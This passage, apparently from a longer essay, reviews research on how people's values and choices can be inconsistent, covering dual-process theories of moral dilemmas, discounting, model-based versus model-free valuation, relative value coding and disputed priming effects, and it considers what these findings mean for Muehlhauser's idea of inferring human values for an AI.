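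A much larger experiment, with over 1,400 participants, found that neither a memory task nor a deadline affected people's judgements. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports that people gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of dilemmas under time pressure and 45.3% when they had to wait, a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction. Across 68 published and unpublished experiments on about 14,000 people, hurrying, tiring or distracting participants, or telling them to think, shifted their judgements by an average of 0.06 standard deviations in the predicted direction. This effect is hard to distinguish from zero, and it disappears after a standard correction for publication bias.

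### Asking the same person twice

Most of these experiments compared one group with another, but Bence Bago and Wim De Neys looked for changes in each person's answers. For *The intuitive greater good* (2019), they asked participants to give the first answer that came to mind, then think it over and answer again. They made deliberation harder the first time by setting a deadline and giving participants something to memorise.

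According to Quinlan and Cohen's figures, people accepted the sacrifice both at first and after deliberating in about 74% of cases, refused both times in 10%, and moved from refusing to accepting in 11%. Of the considered answers that accepted the sacrifice, 87.5% matched the first answer. If people needed deliberation to reach a utilitarian answer, most of those who ended up accepting the sacrifice should have refused at first.

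These results still give Greene some support. In the remaining 5% or so of cases, people must have first accepted the sacrifice and then refused it. So about half of those who began by refusing changed their minds, compared with roughly one in sixteen of those who began by accepting. When thinking changed people's answers, it seems to have moved them mostly towards saving more lives. But some of these changes may only be corrections of hasty mistakes, and when most people favour one answer, most mistakes will be towards the other. Greene could also reply that these dilemmas probably provoked less horror than the footbridge case, since about 85% of the final answers accepted the sacrifice, whereas most people refuse to push the man off the footbridge.

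People who refuse the sacrifice also seem to notice straight away what it would achieve. In three studies in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, people judged some dilemmas in which a moral rule and the number of lives saved favoured different choices, and others in which they favoured the same one. People were less confident and found the judgement harder when the two conflicted, even while doing a demanding memory task. De Neys and his co-author Michał Białek concluded that both answers are intuitive.

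Greene has since accepted much of this. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he says De Neys makes "a compelling case" that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks that emotional and rational processes produce the conflicting responses. His main evidence is that certain kinds of brain damage make people more willing to approve of the killings. On this revised theory, a person may well have two conflicting values, but an observer can't tell them apart by timing the person's answers.

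### Thinking style and moral rules

People who like to deliberate tend to answer moral dilemmas differently from people who trust their feelings. Bartels (2008), in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, gave 71 undergraduates 14 dilemmas and a questionnaire with statements such as "Using my gut feelings usually works well for me". The more a student relied on deliberation rather than intuition, the more utilitarian their answers were (a correlation of 0.39). Students who agreed more with strict moral rules, such as that one should never harm another person, gave less utilitarian answers (−0.32). Patil et al. (2021) ran eight studies of reasoning and utilitarian judgement and also found a positive relationship.

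This is the most consistent evidence for Greene's view, but it compares different people. Students who enjoy thinking may care more about outcomes than those who don't, however quickly they judge. Refusal is also hard to explain as a mere emotional reflex, because students who refused to kill tended to agree more strongly with general rules against harming people, which they rated separately from any dilemma.

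Bartels also changed people's answers without changing how much they thought. He wrote three versions of each dilemma, and each student saw one of them. In the standard version, killing one person would save five others. A vivid version added details, such as the baby struggling for breath, and a catastrophe version raised the number of people in danger from six to 20. On a scale from 0 to 1 (most utilitarian), the average answer was 0.45 for the standard version, 0.37 for the vivid and 0.54 for the catastrophe. The vivid details give no new reason against the act, since anyone can work out that a smothered baby struggles, so their effect looks like framing. The larger number of lives is a real difference that a consistent person might care about.

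His other two studies used policy decisions, like whether to open a dam when doing so would kill two species of fish downstream but save 20 upstream. When people judged a decision to do harm by itself, their thinking style and moral rules affected how much they approved. When they judged it next to the decision to do nothing, they went by the total harm. Comparing the options had much the same effect that Greene expected deliberation to have. Bartels also describes his earlier work with Douglas Medin on people who say that no benefit could justify harming something they cherish. These people seemed less concerned with consequences than others when the procedure drew attention to the harmful act, and more concerned when it drew attention to the harm they could prevent. They cared more about the thing itself, so they cared more both about not harming it and about protecting it.

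Thinking can also give moral rules more influence over people's choices. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences. This counts against the view that deliberation serves only the value of saving lives. The result makes sense if people search for reasons when they deliberate, since "killing is wrong" is an easy reason to find.

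The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *On the Wrong Track*, argues that their choice of dilemmas misled psychologists. The utilitarian answer is counterintuitive in the footbridge case, but not in some other dilemmas. Most people find it obvious that one may tell a small lie to spare someone serious harm, and it takes some effort to conclude, as Kant did, that one may not. If Kahane is right, people need deliberation to go against whatever seems obvious to them, so we can learn little about their values from whether a judgement was quick or considered.

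It is also hard to infer a person's values from their answer. Quinlan and Cohen point out that someone may refuse to push the man because they are following a moral rule, answering at random, or thinking about what a decent person would do. Five professional philosophers examined a widely used set of these dilemmas and found that fewer than half offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option.

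People can also express both values at once if they are asked about each separately. Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon, whose work Bartels describes, asked about a case in which billions of people would die of a virus unless someone pushed the man. Of those asked, 68% said pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24% said it would be wrong, all things considered. So at least 44% thought it would break a rule and still not be wrong. A single yes-or-no question would have recorded only one of those judgements.

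### Giving in a hurry

If intuition makes people follow moral rules, it might also make them generous. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, using a game in which four strangers decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally. If each player starts with $4 and they all put in everything, each ends up with $8. But a player who keeps her $4 while the others give all of theirs ends up with $10. People who had to decide in less than ten seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least that long.

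Rand and his colleagues thought that people develop a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life. If people stop to think, they notice that cooperating doesn't benefit them in an anonymous game played once. This would be a weaker finding than showing that people are generous by intuition and selfish on reflection. A player who gives because she hasn't yet worked out how to make the most money may want the same thing before and after thinking, just as someone who first says that the ball costs ten cents wants the right answer throughout.

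The effect itself is doubtful. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, combined results from 21 laboratories that repeated one of the original experiments. In the group that had to hurry, 65.9% of participants missed the deadline. Rand and his colleagues had left such people out of their analysis. This is risky because, although random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, those who manage to answer in ten seconds may be unusually generous or quick to understand the rules. The hurried group gave 0.37 percentage points less than the group that had to wait when everyone was counted, but 10.37 points more when those who missed their time limits were left out. The apparent effect of hurry therefore probably came from comparing different kinds of people.

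Meta-analyses disagree about whether intuition makes people more cooperative. Rand (2016) pooled 67 studies and found that people who relied on intuition cooperated more when they had nothing to gain from it. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 experiments and found a much smaller effect, with no clear effect left after excluding six experiments that told participants to rely on emotion rather than reason. Telling people to follow their feelings is different from giving them less time to think. It may bring out a different value, or it may just hint that the experimenter expects kindness.

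### Plans that change as a reward gets closer

People's valuations can also change as time passes. Someone choosing between $100 in 30 days and $120 in 37 days may choose the $120. But on day 30, when she can have the $100 immediately, she may take it instead, even though neither payment has changed and she has had a month to think.

Psychologists and economists often describe such reversals with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more gently after that. In the simplest version, a reward of A dollars after a delay of D days has a present value of

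V = A / (1 + kD)

where k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 0.05, her valuations go like this:

| Days until the $100 | Value of the $100 | Value of the $120, a week later | She prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 40.0 | 42.1 | $120 |
| 15 | 57.1 | 57.1 | neither |
| 7 | 74.1 | 70.6 | $100 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 88.9 | $100 |

An extra week adds little to a month's wait, but once she can take the $100 immediately, she dislikes waiting that week more than she values the extra $20.

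The alternative is exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. At 2% a day, the $120 is worth about 4% more than the $100 whether the first payment is a month away or due today. Someone who discounts this way may be very impatient, but her preference between the two sums never reverses just because time has passed.

One formula with one value of k produces both the person's plan and her later change of mind, so a reversal doesn't show that there are two processes, let alone that one of them is hasty. It will often feel to her as if the plan was her considered judgement and the change of mind was an impulse, and she may lock her savings away to stop herself. But she could think carefully on day 30 and still take the $100. In a sense her values haven't changed either. She wants more money and wants it soon throughout, but the amount she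 will give up to avoid a week's wait changes.

Many experiments on discounting ask people on a single day about near and distant rewards, and infer that they would change their minds later. Yoram Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested this by asking the same people again some weeks later. About half made consistent choices over time. Of those who changed, about half had treated near and distant rewards alike on any given day, so hyperbolic discounting can't explain their changes. They may have needed money by then, or felt differently about waiting. An observer who assumed that everyone discounts hyperbolically would misread these reversals.

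### Do philosophers agree with themselves?

A minute's thought in an experiment is little deliberation compared with the decades philosophers have spent on the trolley problem. If deliberation led people to utilitarian answers, philosophers should have reached them by now. Most haven't adopted the utilitarian view, though Bartels quotes the utilitarian R. M. Hare, who was prepared to bet that people would do so on reflection, at least with realistic examples. In a survey of philosophers that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, about 63% favoured diverting the trolley, but only 22% favoured pushing the man off the footbridge and 56% opposed it. Most people without training make much the same judgements.

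Philosophers might still be more consistent than other people, even if they don't all become utilitarians. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested this in two studies. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave professional philosophers and others pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, such as the principle that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. A philosopher would normally use a principle like this to settle a conflict between two intuitions, but here whether they endorsed it depended partly on which case they saw first.

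One explanation for the effect of order is that people try to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death may feel that she has to judge diverting the trolley more harshly too. If she had considered diverting the trolley first, she would have approved of it and then needed to find some difference between the cases to justify condemning the push. In each order, she makes her second judgement fit her first, as a careful thinker should.

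Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave some participants more opportunity to reflect in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). Before answering trolley problems and a version of the disease problem, these participants had to pause and consider other ways of describing the case. The pause didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers were as susceptible to these effects as other academics, including philosophers who said they were experts on these issues and those who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

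Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann (2022), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested ethicists and lay people for five biases, and the ethicists did slightly better on some of them. A forced pause in an online survey is also a weak substitute for the months a philosopher might spend on a paper, with colleagues pointing out where her judgements clash. That kind of deliberation may well remove some inconsistencies. But nobody has randomly assigned philosophers to start their careers with the footbridge case or the switch case, so we don't know whether they would reach the same views.

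## Does the brain contain separate valuation systems?

Neuroscientists often sort valuations by how the brain calculates them, not by how long they take. A common scheme distinguishes model-based, model-free and Pavlovian calculations, which can produce different values for something as simple as a biscuit.

Suppose a woman goes into her kitchen at four every afternoon and takes a biscuit from the cupboard. Today she has had a huge lunch, and a biscuit would make her feel sick. Someone has also moved the biscuits to a plate on the table.

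Model-based valuation estimates an action's likely results and how good they would be for her now, which favours leaving the kitchen. Model-free valuation rates an action by how rewarding it has been in the past. Opening the cupboard at four has been rewarding hundreds of times, so it still gets a high rating, even though she is full and the cupboard is empty. Pavlovian valuation attaches built-in responses to things that signal food or danger, so the sight of the plate makes her mouth water and makes her reach for it. If she takes a biscuit, an observer who relies on revealed preference will record that she wanted one.

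Pavlovian responses can persist even when they are self-defeating. In a 1986 experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks kept approaching food that moved away when they approached and towards them when they retreated.

Model-free valuation is slow to change because of how it learns. In a simple version, each time someone performs an action, its value changes as follows:

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

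Suppose opening the cupboard has a value of 10, the learning rate α is 0.1, and a biscuit is now worth −5 to the woman. One unpleasant biscuit lowers the value only to 8.5, and it takes eleven to bring it below zero. Knowing that she is full doesn't lower the value, because this method stores a single number for the action and no record of what the reward was.

The clearest evidence for separate systems comes from rats. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, then make it dislike the food by using a drug that makes it ill. They then count how often it presses the lever, withholding food so that it can't learn anything new from pressing. Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that moderately trained rats press much less, as if they knew that pressing leads to the food they now dislike, while rats with long training keep pressing. Damage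 to a brain region called the dorsolateral striatum makes heavily trained rats sensitive to the food's change in value again, while damage to another region, the prelimbic cortex, makes moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

A single rat can show both patterns within one sequence of actions. Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were full, they went on pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. An observer could draw opposite conclusions from the two actions about whether the rats wanted food.

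O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli review evidence in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* that people also have all three kinds of valuation. The cruder kinds are fast and need little computation, which helps an animal fleeing a predator. But the boundaries between the three kinds are blurred. The updating rule above can't explain why some Pavlovian responses change as soon as an animal stops wanting a food, before it has tried the food again.

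### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed the best-known test of model-based and model-free valuation in people, the two-step task, in 2011. In a later version for children, each round goes like this:

1. The player picks one of two spaceships.
2. The ship flies to one of two planets. Each ship reaches its usual planet 70% of the time and the other planet 30% of the time.
3. The player picks one of the two aliens on that planet.
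4. The alien either gives her treasure or doesn't. Each alien's chance of having treasure drifts slowly during the game, so she has to keep learning.

Suppose the blue ship usually goes to the red planet, but this time it goes to the purple planet, and the player finds treasure there. A model-free learner will tend to take the blue ship again, because taking it led to treasure. A model-based learner will value the purple planet more and tend to take the other ship, which usually goes there.

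| Last round | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual planet, treasure | same ship | same ship |
| Usual planet, no treasure | other ship | other ship |
| Unusual planet, treasure | same ship | other ship |
| Unusual planet, no treasure | other ship | same ship |

Suppose the best alien on the red planet has treasure 60% of the time and the best on the purple planet 40%. The blue ship then gives a 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 chance of treasure, and the other ship 0.46. If the player raises her estimate for the purple planet to 70%, the blue ship's chance becomes 0.63 and the other ship's 0.67, so she should switch.

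Adults usually seem to combine model-free and model-based choice. They tend to repeat a choice that brought treasure, but less often when the ship went to the planet it rarely visits. Drummond and Niv report that young children look mostly model-free and that the model-based pattern emerges in adolescence. Stress, or having to remember something during the game, makes adults look less model-based.

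But planning gains the player little. Before she found the treasure, the planets differed by 20 percentage points, but the ships differed by only 8. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original task gave people little incentive to plan. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports that the demands of the environment guide which method people use. A model-free choice in this game may therefore only mean that planning wasn't worth the effort.

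Both methods are also ways of seeking the same treasure, so the task can show that people estimate an action's worth in two ways, but not that they have two sets of values. The same may be true in the kitchen, where the high rating for opening the cupboard is an outdated estimate of how much the woman would enjoy what she found there.

### Muehlhauser's hidden utility function

Luke Muehlhauser thought this might help people who are trying to give an AI human values. Around the time of his paper with Helm, he suggested that people may have a "hidden" utility function in the model-based system, which their choices don't reveal because the model-free and Pavlovian systems also affect those choices. An AI could then be designed to follow the model-based system's preferences, suitably extended by reflection, and ignore those of the other two systems. The woman in the kitchen would probably approve,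 since she would rather an AI helped her avoid feeling sick than helped her open the cupboard.

For this to work, at least four things would have to be true:

- The brain has separate valuation systems, and an observer can tell what each one contributes.
- People's inconsistencies come mainly from the model-free and Pavlovian systems, or from conflict between the systems.
- The model-based system's own valuations are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them.
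- On reflection, people would side with the model-based system when the others disagree with it.

Muehlhauser acknowledged that nobody knew how the three systems might influence one another or combine to produce a choice, or whether the model-based system uses anything like a coherent utility function. He also relayed a warning from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that people might agree to keep only the coherent part and then find that love and friendship were in the other two systems.

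Yudkowsky's worry has a partial answer. Model-based valuation predicts an action's results, but it also requires a value for each result. The woman didn't deduce that nausea is bad, for example. Love and friendship could likewise enter her plans as things she cares about, even if her affection for her friends began as an unreflective response. But then the model-based system may get some of its values from the other two systems, so it isn't a separate source of values that could replace them.

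Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that research on planning has mostly been about how animals learn what leads to what, and little of it addresses why food loses its value to a full animal. They propose that people track how far they are from several desired states, such as being fed, healthy, financially secure or morally good, and value whatever brings them closer. On this account, a person's ranking of options would change with her needs. A utility function could represent that if it included her current state, but an observer would have to know that state.

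It is also doubtful that the other two systems cause most of the inconsistencies. Nobody who read the disease problem had been rewarded in the past for saving exactly 200 people, so model-free learning can't easily explain why the wording mattered. The word "die" might trigger a Pavlovian aversion, but that wouldn't explain why Lichtenstein's student bid more for one bet and chose the other, since he stood by both answers on reflection. If his answers came from model-based valuation, that system didn't contain a single ranking of the bets.

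### Can an observer tell the systems apart?

Much of the evidence for model-free valuation in people came from the two-step task. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Hare and Feher da Silva, 2020) argued that researchers had misread this evidence. Someone may plan her choices but misunderstand the task, for example by thinking that a ship is more likely to find treasure if it found some last time. Simulations showed that a player who plans with a mistaken understanding of the task can easily look like someone who mixes planning with model-free learning.

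They then gave people fuller instructions, with a story that explained why ships or magic carpets sometimes ended up in the wrong place. These players chose mostly as model-based learners would, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. The samples were small, though. Their 2018 poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, lists 21 people in the magic-carpet version and 24 in the spaceship version. The opposite mistake is also possible. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), they showed that in some variants of the task, a purely model-free learner produces the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

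If people are mostly planners, an observer has fewer habits to filter out, which makes Muehlhauser's approach easier. But it also becomes harder to attribute people's inconsistencies to habit. When someone's choices look habitual, the observer has to ask whether that person has a false belief about what their actions will lead to.

Clear instructions don't remove all unwanted learning. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) had 504 people choose between coloured shapes or, in a story version, coloured leaves for a wizard's potion. Only the colour affected the chance of a reward. Participants were told that the side of the screen didn't matter, and they had to pass a quiz on the rules. Yet when the next round offered two different colours, they were about four percentage points more likely to pick the same side again if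 that side had just brought a reward. The bias persisted in another group who practised over three days, and also appeared when the researchers reanalysed data from 50 people who had done a two-step task with story-based instructions.

This is a good example of the sort of valuation Muehlhauser wanted to discard. The participants knew the side was irrelevant, and favouring it cost them money. But the effect was small, and the researchers could identify it as a mistake because they had written the rules. It would be harder to tell whether someone's attachment to her usual seat in a café was a mistake.

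An observer could isolate model-based valuations by ignoring people's automatic reactions if automatic valuations were always model-free. A 2019 experiment by Benedek Kurdi, Samuel Gershman and Mahzarin Banaji seemed to show that they were. Participants learned that choosing one invented social group led to a certain shape and then to points, while choosing the other led to a different shape and a loss. Later, without seeing the groups, they learned that the shapes had swapped results. Most could say which group would now bring points, but their automatic preference for the group that had originally brought points didn't change. The experiment measured this preference with the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort things when one group shares a key with pleasant words and when it shares one with unpleasant words.

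Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, suspected that people had decided the first group was kinder and that they saw no reason to change their minds when the shapes changed. In a repeat of the experiment with 751 people, participants rated that group as morally better whether or not the shapes had swapped. Their considered feelings about the groups didn't change either. So the experiment couldn't show that automatic valuations in particular were model-free.

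In their second experiment, with 989 people, Melnikoff and Kurdi replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds. Participants tried to raise a big pig by putting one or the other into a machine, which then gave a piglet food or water. One of these made the piglet grow and the other made it shrink. After 20 rounds, some participants learned that food and water had swapped effects, while others learned that the next prize would go to the smallest pig. No one used the pinecones or seeds again before the test, so a model-free learner would have kept its old preference. But the automatic preference for whichever had worked before fell from 0.38 on the test's scale to about 0.2 in both sets of participants.

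The third experiment, with 832 people, measured automatic preferences differently. Participants saw a pinecone or a seed for less than a tenth of a second, then an abstract painting, and judged only the painting. People tend to rate a painting as more pleasant if they like what they saw just before it. This time the preference fell from 0.21 to 0.03 after either change.

A perfect planner would have reversed its preference. Neither people's automatic preferences nor their considered ratings reversed, so the result doesn't show that only the automatic preferences were out of date. Melnikoff and Kurdi also allow that automatic valuation may be model-free at the moment of choice. Between decisions, the brain could use its model of the world to imagine experiences and update its stored values as if those experiences had happened. There would then be two methods of valuation, but planning would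 already have shaped the values that the model-free method uses. An observer who ignored someone's automatic reactions would therefore miss some of the results of her planning.

### Choosing without stored values

Muehlhauser's three systems all assign values to options, and the brain then compares those values. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain usually does this. They define value as a single number for what something is worth on a scale common to all goods. They accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it needs to, but argue that people often choose without them.

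For example, someone looking for a flat could compare flats one feature at a time and pick the one that wins on the most features, without ever scoring a whole flat. But this method can produce cycles. Suppose three flats rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on price, B, C, A on location and C, A, B on size. A beats B on price and size, B beats C on price and location, and C beats A on location and size. If she chooses between two at a time, no utility function can represent her choices, even though she ranks the flats consistently on each feature.

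People can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In some learning methods, an action becomes more likely when it turns out better than expected and less likely when it turns out worse. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Such a learner may end up always taking the third action. An observer would see a firm preference for the third action over the fourth, though both bring the same amount of juice, and couldn't tell that the second was better than the first.

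Brain recordings don't clearly refute this view. The activity of many neurons rises and falls with how much an animal seems to value an option, but so do attention, arousal and readiness to act. Hayden and Niv suggest a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice together should produce much the same activity as one offer of 0.10 millilitres. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

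If Hayden and Niv are right, researchers can't expect to read a person's utility function from her brain. But she might still have consistent preferences, because she could have learned to choose in a way that fits a utility function perfectly without storing any of its numbers. Their argument is a problem for the idea that the brain stores a utility function, more than for the idea that a utility function could describe what people choose.

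### Values that depend on the alternatives

Some of the neurons that Hayden and Niv discuss responded weakly to a reward when a better one was available, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This is relative value coding, in which the brain represents how good something is compared with a reference point or the other options.

Neurons can only fire so fast, and their firing is noisy. If they represented the value of everything from a crumb to a feast on one fixed scale, two similar snacks would produce almost the same activity. Using the full range of firing rates for the options at hand makes small differences easier to detect. The eye adjusts to a dark room in a similar way.

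Juechems, Altun and colleagues (2022), in *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands*, give the example of an animal that looks for food in two areas, one with patches worth 5 and 6 and the other with patches worth 20 and 21. The table shows two ways of coding these values. Range adaptation, in its usual form, sets the worst patch in each area to 0 and the best to 1. Divisive normalisation divides each patch's value by the total for its area.

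| Patch | Actual value | Range adaptation | Divisive normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.55 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 0.49 |
| D | 21 | 1 | 0.51 |

Either code lets the animal pick the better patch within each area. But between B and C, both codes rank B higher, even though it has less than a third as much food as C.

People make mistakes like this. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (2015), Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn about pairs of options that could win money and pairs that could lose it. People later chose between the worse option from a winning pair and the better option from a losing pair. If they had also seen during learning what the rejected options would have brought, they tended to pick the option from the losing pair, even though it could only lose them money. *Learning relative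 values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) also found that people's first choices in a new context followed values they had learned relative to the old alternatives. Activity in the striatum tracked those relative values, and the study found no brain signal suited to teaching people the objective values.

These preferences are inconsistent across contexts, but they are easier to correct than Macbeth's. Nobody prefers losing money to winning it, and the people in these experiments would presumably have changed their answers if they had seen the odds. An observer who knew which options someone had learned about together could also predict their mistakes.

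How people learn values also depends on what they expect to use them for. Juechems and colleagues asked people to learn the market prices of replica antiques and cars, shown in pairs, so that they could advise a manufacturer on what to make. After the first set, one group chose only between items they had seen paired together, while the other also chose between items from different pairs. Both groups then learned the prices of a second set in the same way and took a surprise test on every possible pairing.

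In the first experiment, with 46 people, those who had already faced mixed pairs scored around 11 percentage points higher on the test. The most informative choices were between an item worth about 280 that had been the better one in its pair and items worth about 300 and 320 that had each been the worse one in theirs. People who had seen only fixed pairs tended to prefer the 280 item, while those who had faced mixed pairs leaned slightly towards the more valuable items. The price estimates of those who had faced mixed pairs were also closer to an absolute scale. A preregistered online replication with 224 people produced the same pattern, though the difference in overall accuracy was modest. Both groups included exceptions, and many people who had no reason to expect mixed pairs seemed to learn fairly absolute values anyway.

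*Training diversity promotes absolute-value-guided choice* (2022) provides similar evidence. Juechems and colleagues think people may learn whichever kind of value a task requires, which may help explain why some studies find absolute values in the brain and others find only relative ones. But their participants were learning prices someone else had set, so there was a correct scale to learn. When people judge how much a friendship or a career matters, an observer has no market price to check their answers against. If he warns them in advance that they will have to compare the two, they may answer more consistently, but he won't know whether they would have ranked them the same way without the warning.

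## Can incidental cues change what people value?

People who expect to compare two things have a reason to learn the values of those things differently. Psychologists who study priming have made the more surprising claim that cues irrelevant to a decision can influence it unnoticed. A prime differs from a frame because it carries no information about the options. The frame "400 people will die" describes one of the programs in the disease problem, but the smell of a bakery has nothing to do with either program. If such cues had strong effects, an observer would need to know what a person had just smelled, touched and read to interpret their choices.

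The idea grew out of well-established research on memory. People recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just read "nurse" rather than "cat". The usual explanation is that activating one concept partly activates others linked to it. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, distinguish this from social priming, in which the activated concept influences attitudes or behaviour. In 1996, for example, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing words associated with old age.

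The theory, applied to values, is that a cue makes one of a person's values more active, so that it weighs more in her next judgement. Someone who wants to be both rich and helpful might give less to charity after seeing a picture of banknotes. She would still have both values, but someone who observed her only then would misjudge how much weight she usually gives each.

### Bread, foul smells and clean hands

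Muehlhauser and Helm wrote in 2012, citing three studies, that people's moral judgements are "significantly affected" by the presence of freshly baked bread, by a fart spray too faint to notice consciously, and by whether people feel clean.

The 1994 paper on pleasant smells, by Robert Baron and a colleague, was about task performance and helping, not moral judgement. The closest experiment to the bread example is in Baron's later paper, *The Sweet Smell of... Helping* (1997). His accomplices dropped a pen or asked for change for a dollar in a large shopping mall, and passers-by helped more often near pleasant smells such as baking cookies or roasting coffee. They also reported better moods. A good mood could make people helpful without changing their moral views, so even if the smell of bread does make people kinder, that would not support Muehlhauser and Helm's claim. Baron also did not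 assign shoppers at random to scented and unscented places. He tried to match the places, but shoppers near the food may have been in less of a hurry than those outside a clothes shop. First Nerve (2012), a blog about smell, discussed a follow-up by Nicolas Guéguen, also in shopping malls, and added a note in 2019 that several of his studies, including this one, had come into question.

In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues reported four experiments. In the first, people filled in a questionnaire next to a rubbish bin that the experimenters had either left clean or sprayed lightly or heavily with fart spray. They rated how wrong four actions were, such as releasing a documentary over the objections of immigrants who hadn't realised they were being filmed. People near a smelly bin judged all four more harshly. But even the light dose gave off a mild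 odour, so the experiment was a poor test of smells that people don't consciously notice.

The other three experiments evoked disgust with a room, a memory and a video. In all three, the effect depended on how sensitive people were to sensations in their own bodies. This may be because people mistake a queasy feeling for a reaction to the act they are judging. But dividing participants into types also makes researchers more likely to find an effect by chance.

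Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished results. On average, disgust made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, with somewhat larger effects for tastes and smells. This small effect may not be real, because the average fell to −0.01 when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of successful experiments to get published more often than unsuccessful ones. They regard even 0.11 as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had confounds that could produce the same result. Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, still describes the wider debate about disgust and morality as unresolved.

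There is better evidence that lasting differences in disgust are linked to differences in moral judgement. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgements (a correlation of 0.23). Lasting differences are much less of a problem for an observer, since an easily disgusted person is presumably like that on most days, whatever their surroundings.

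Studies of cleanliness had conflicting results before anyone tried to replicate them. Schnall, Jennifer Benton and Sophie Harvey reported in *With a Clean Conscience* (2008) that cleanliness makes moral judgements milder. Medical Xpress' *Cleanliness can compromise moral judgment* (2008) describes the two experiments. In one, students saw words such as "pure", "washed" and "immaculate" before judging acts like keeping the money from a wallet they had found or lying on a CV. In the other, students watched a disgusting film clip, and half then washed their hands. Both the words and the washing seemed to make students more lenient.

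The study that Muehlhauser and Helm cited, by Chen-Bo Zhong and colleagues, found the opposite. Pacific Standard's *Cleanliness is Next to Self-Righteousness* reports that half of the 58 Toronto students in the study cleaned their hands with an antiseptic wipe before touching the keyboard. All the students then rated the morality of smoking, littering, adultery and three other things, and those who had cleaned their hands judged more harshly. According to The Psychologist, reading a text about being clean had the same effect in another of Zhong's experiments, apparently because it made people think they were more moral than their peers.

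Washing may make moral judgments milder by removing disgust that people would otherwise direct at the deed, or harsher by making them feel pure enough to condemn others. But a theory that can explain both results didn't predict either. In 2014 David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated both of the 2008 experiments with much larger samples and found no effect. Their paper, *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, reports that researchers had by then also credited washing with easing guilt, getting rid of feelings of bad luck and making people do worse at a task after failing.

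### Money and the Ten Commandments

Reminders of money or religion are a better test of whether cues affect values, because they bring to mind something people care about. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported in 2006 that reminders of money made people less helpful. Some later experiments used subtler cues, such as a faint image of $100 bills behind on-screen instructions. In 2019 Paul Lodder and colleagues combined 246 results on reminders of money and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations.

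But *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the average effect in Lodder's preregistered studies was only 0.01. Researchers who preregister a study commit publicly to a method and an analysis before they collect the data, which makes it harder to keep trying analyses until one succeeds. The project by Klein and colleagues that confirmed the effect of wording in the disease problem also tested priming with money and with the American flag, and neither worked.

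The best-known moral reminder comes from a 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely. They gave people an incentive to overstate how many number puzzles they had solved. Some participants first recalled the Ten Commandments, while others recalled ten books they had read in high school. Among those who had a chance to cheat, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than those who had recalled books. Mazar and her colleagues argued that people cheat only as far as they can still think well of themselves, so a moral reminder should make them cheat less.

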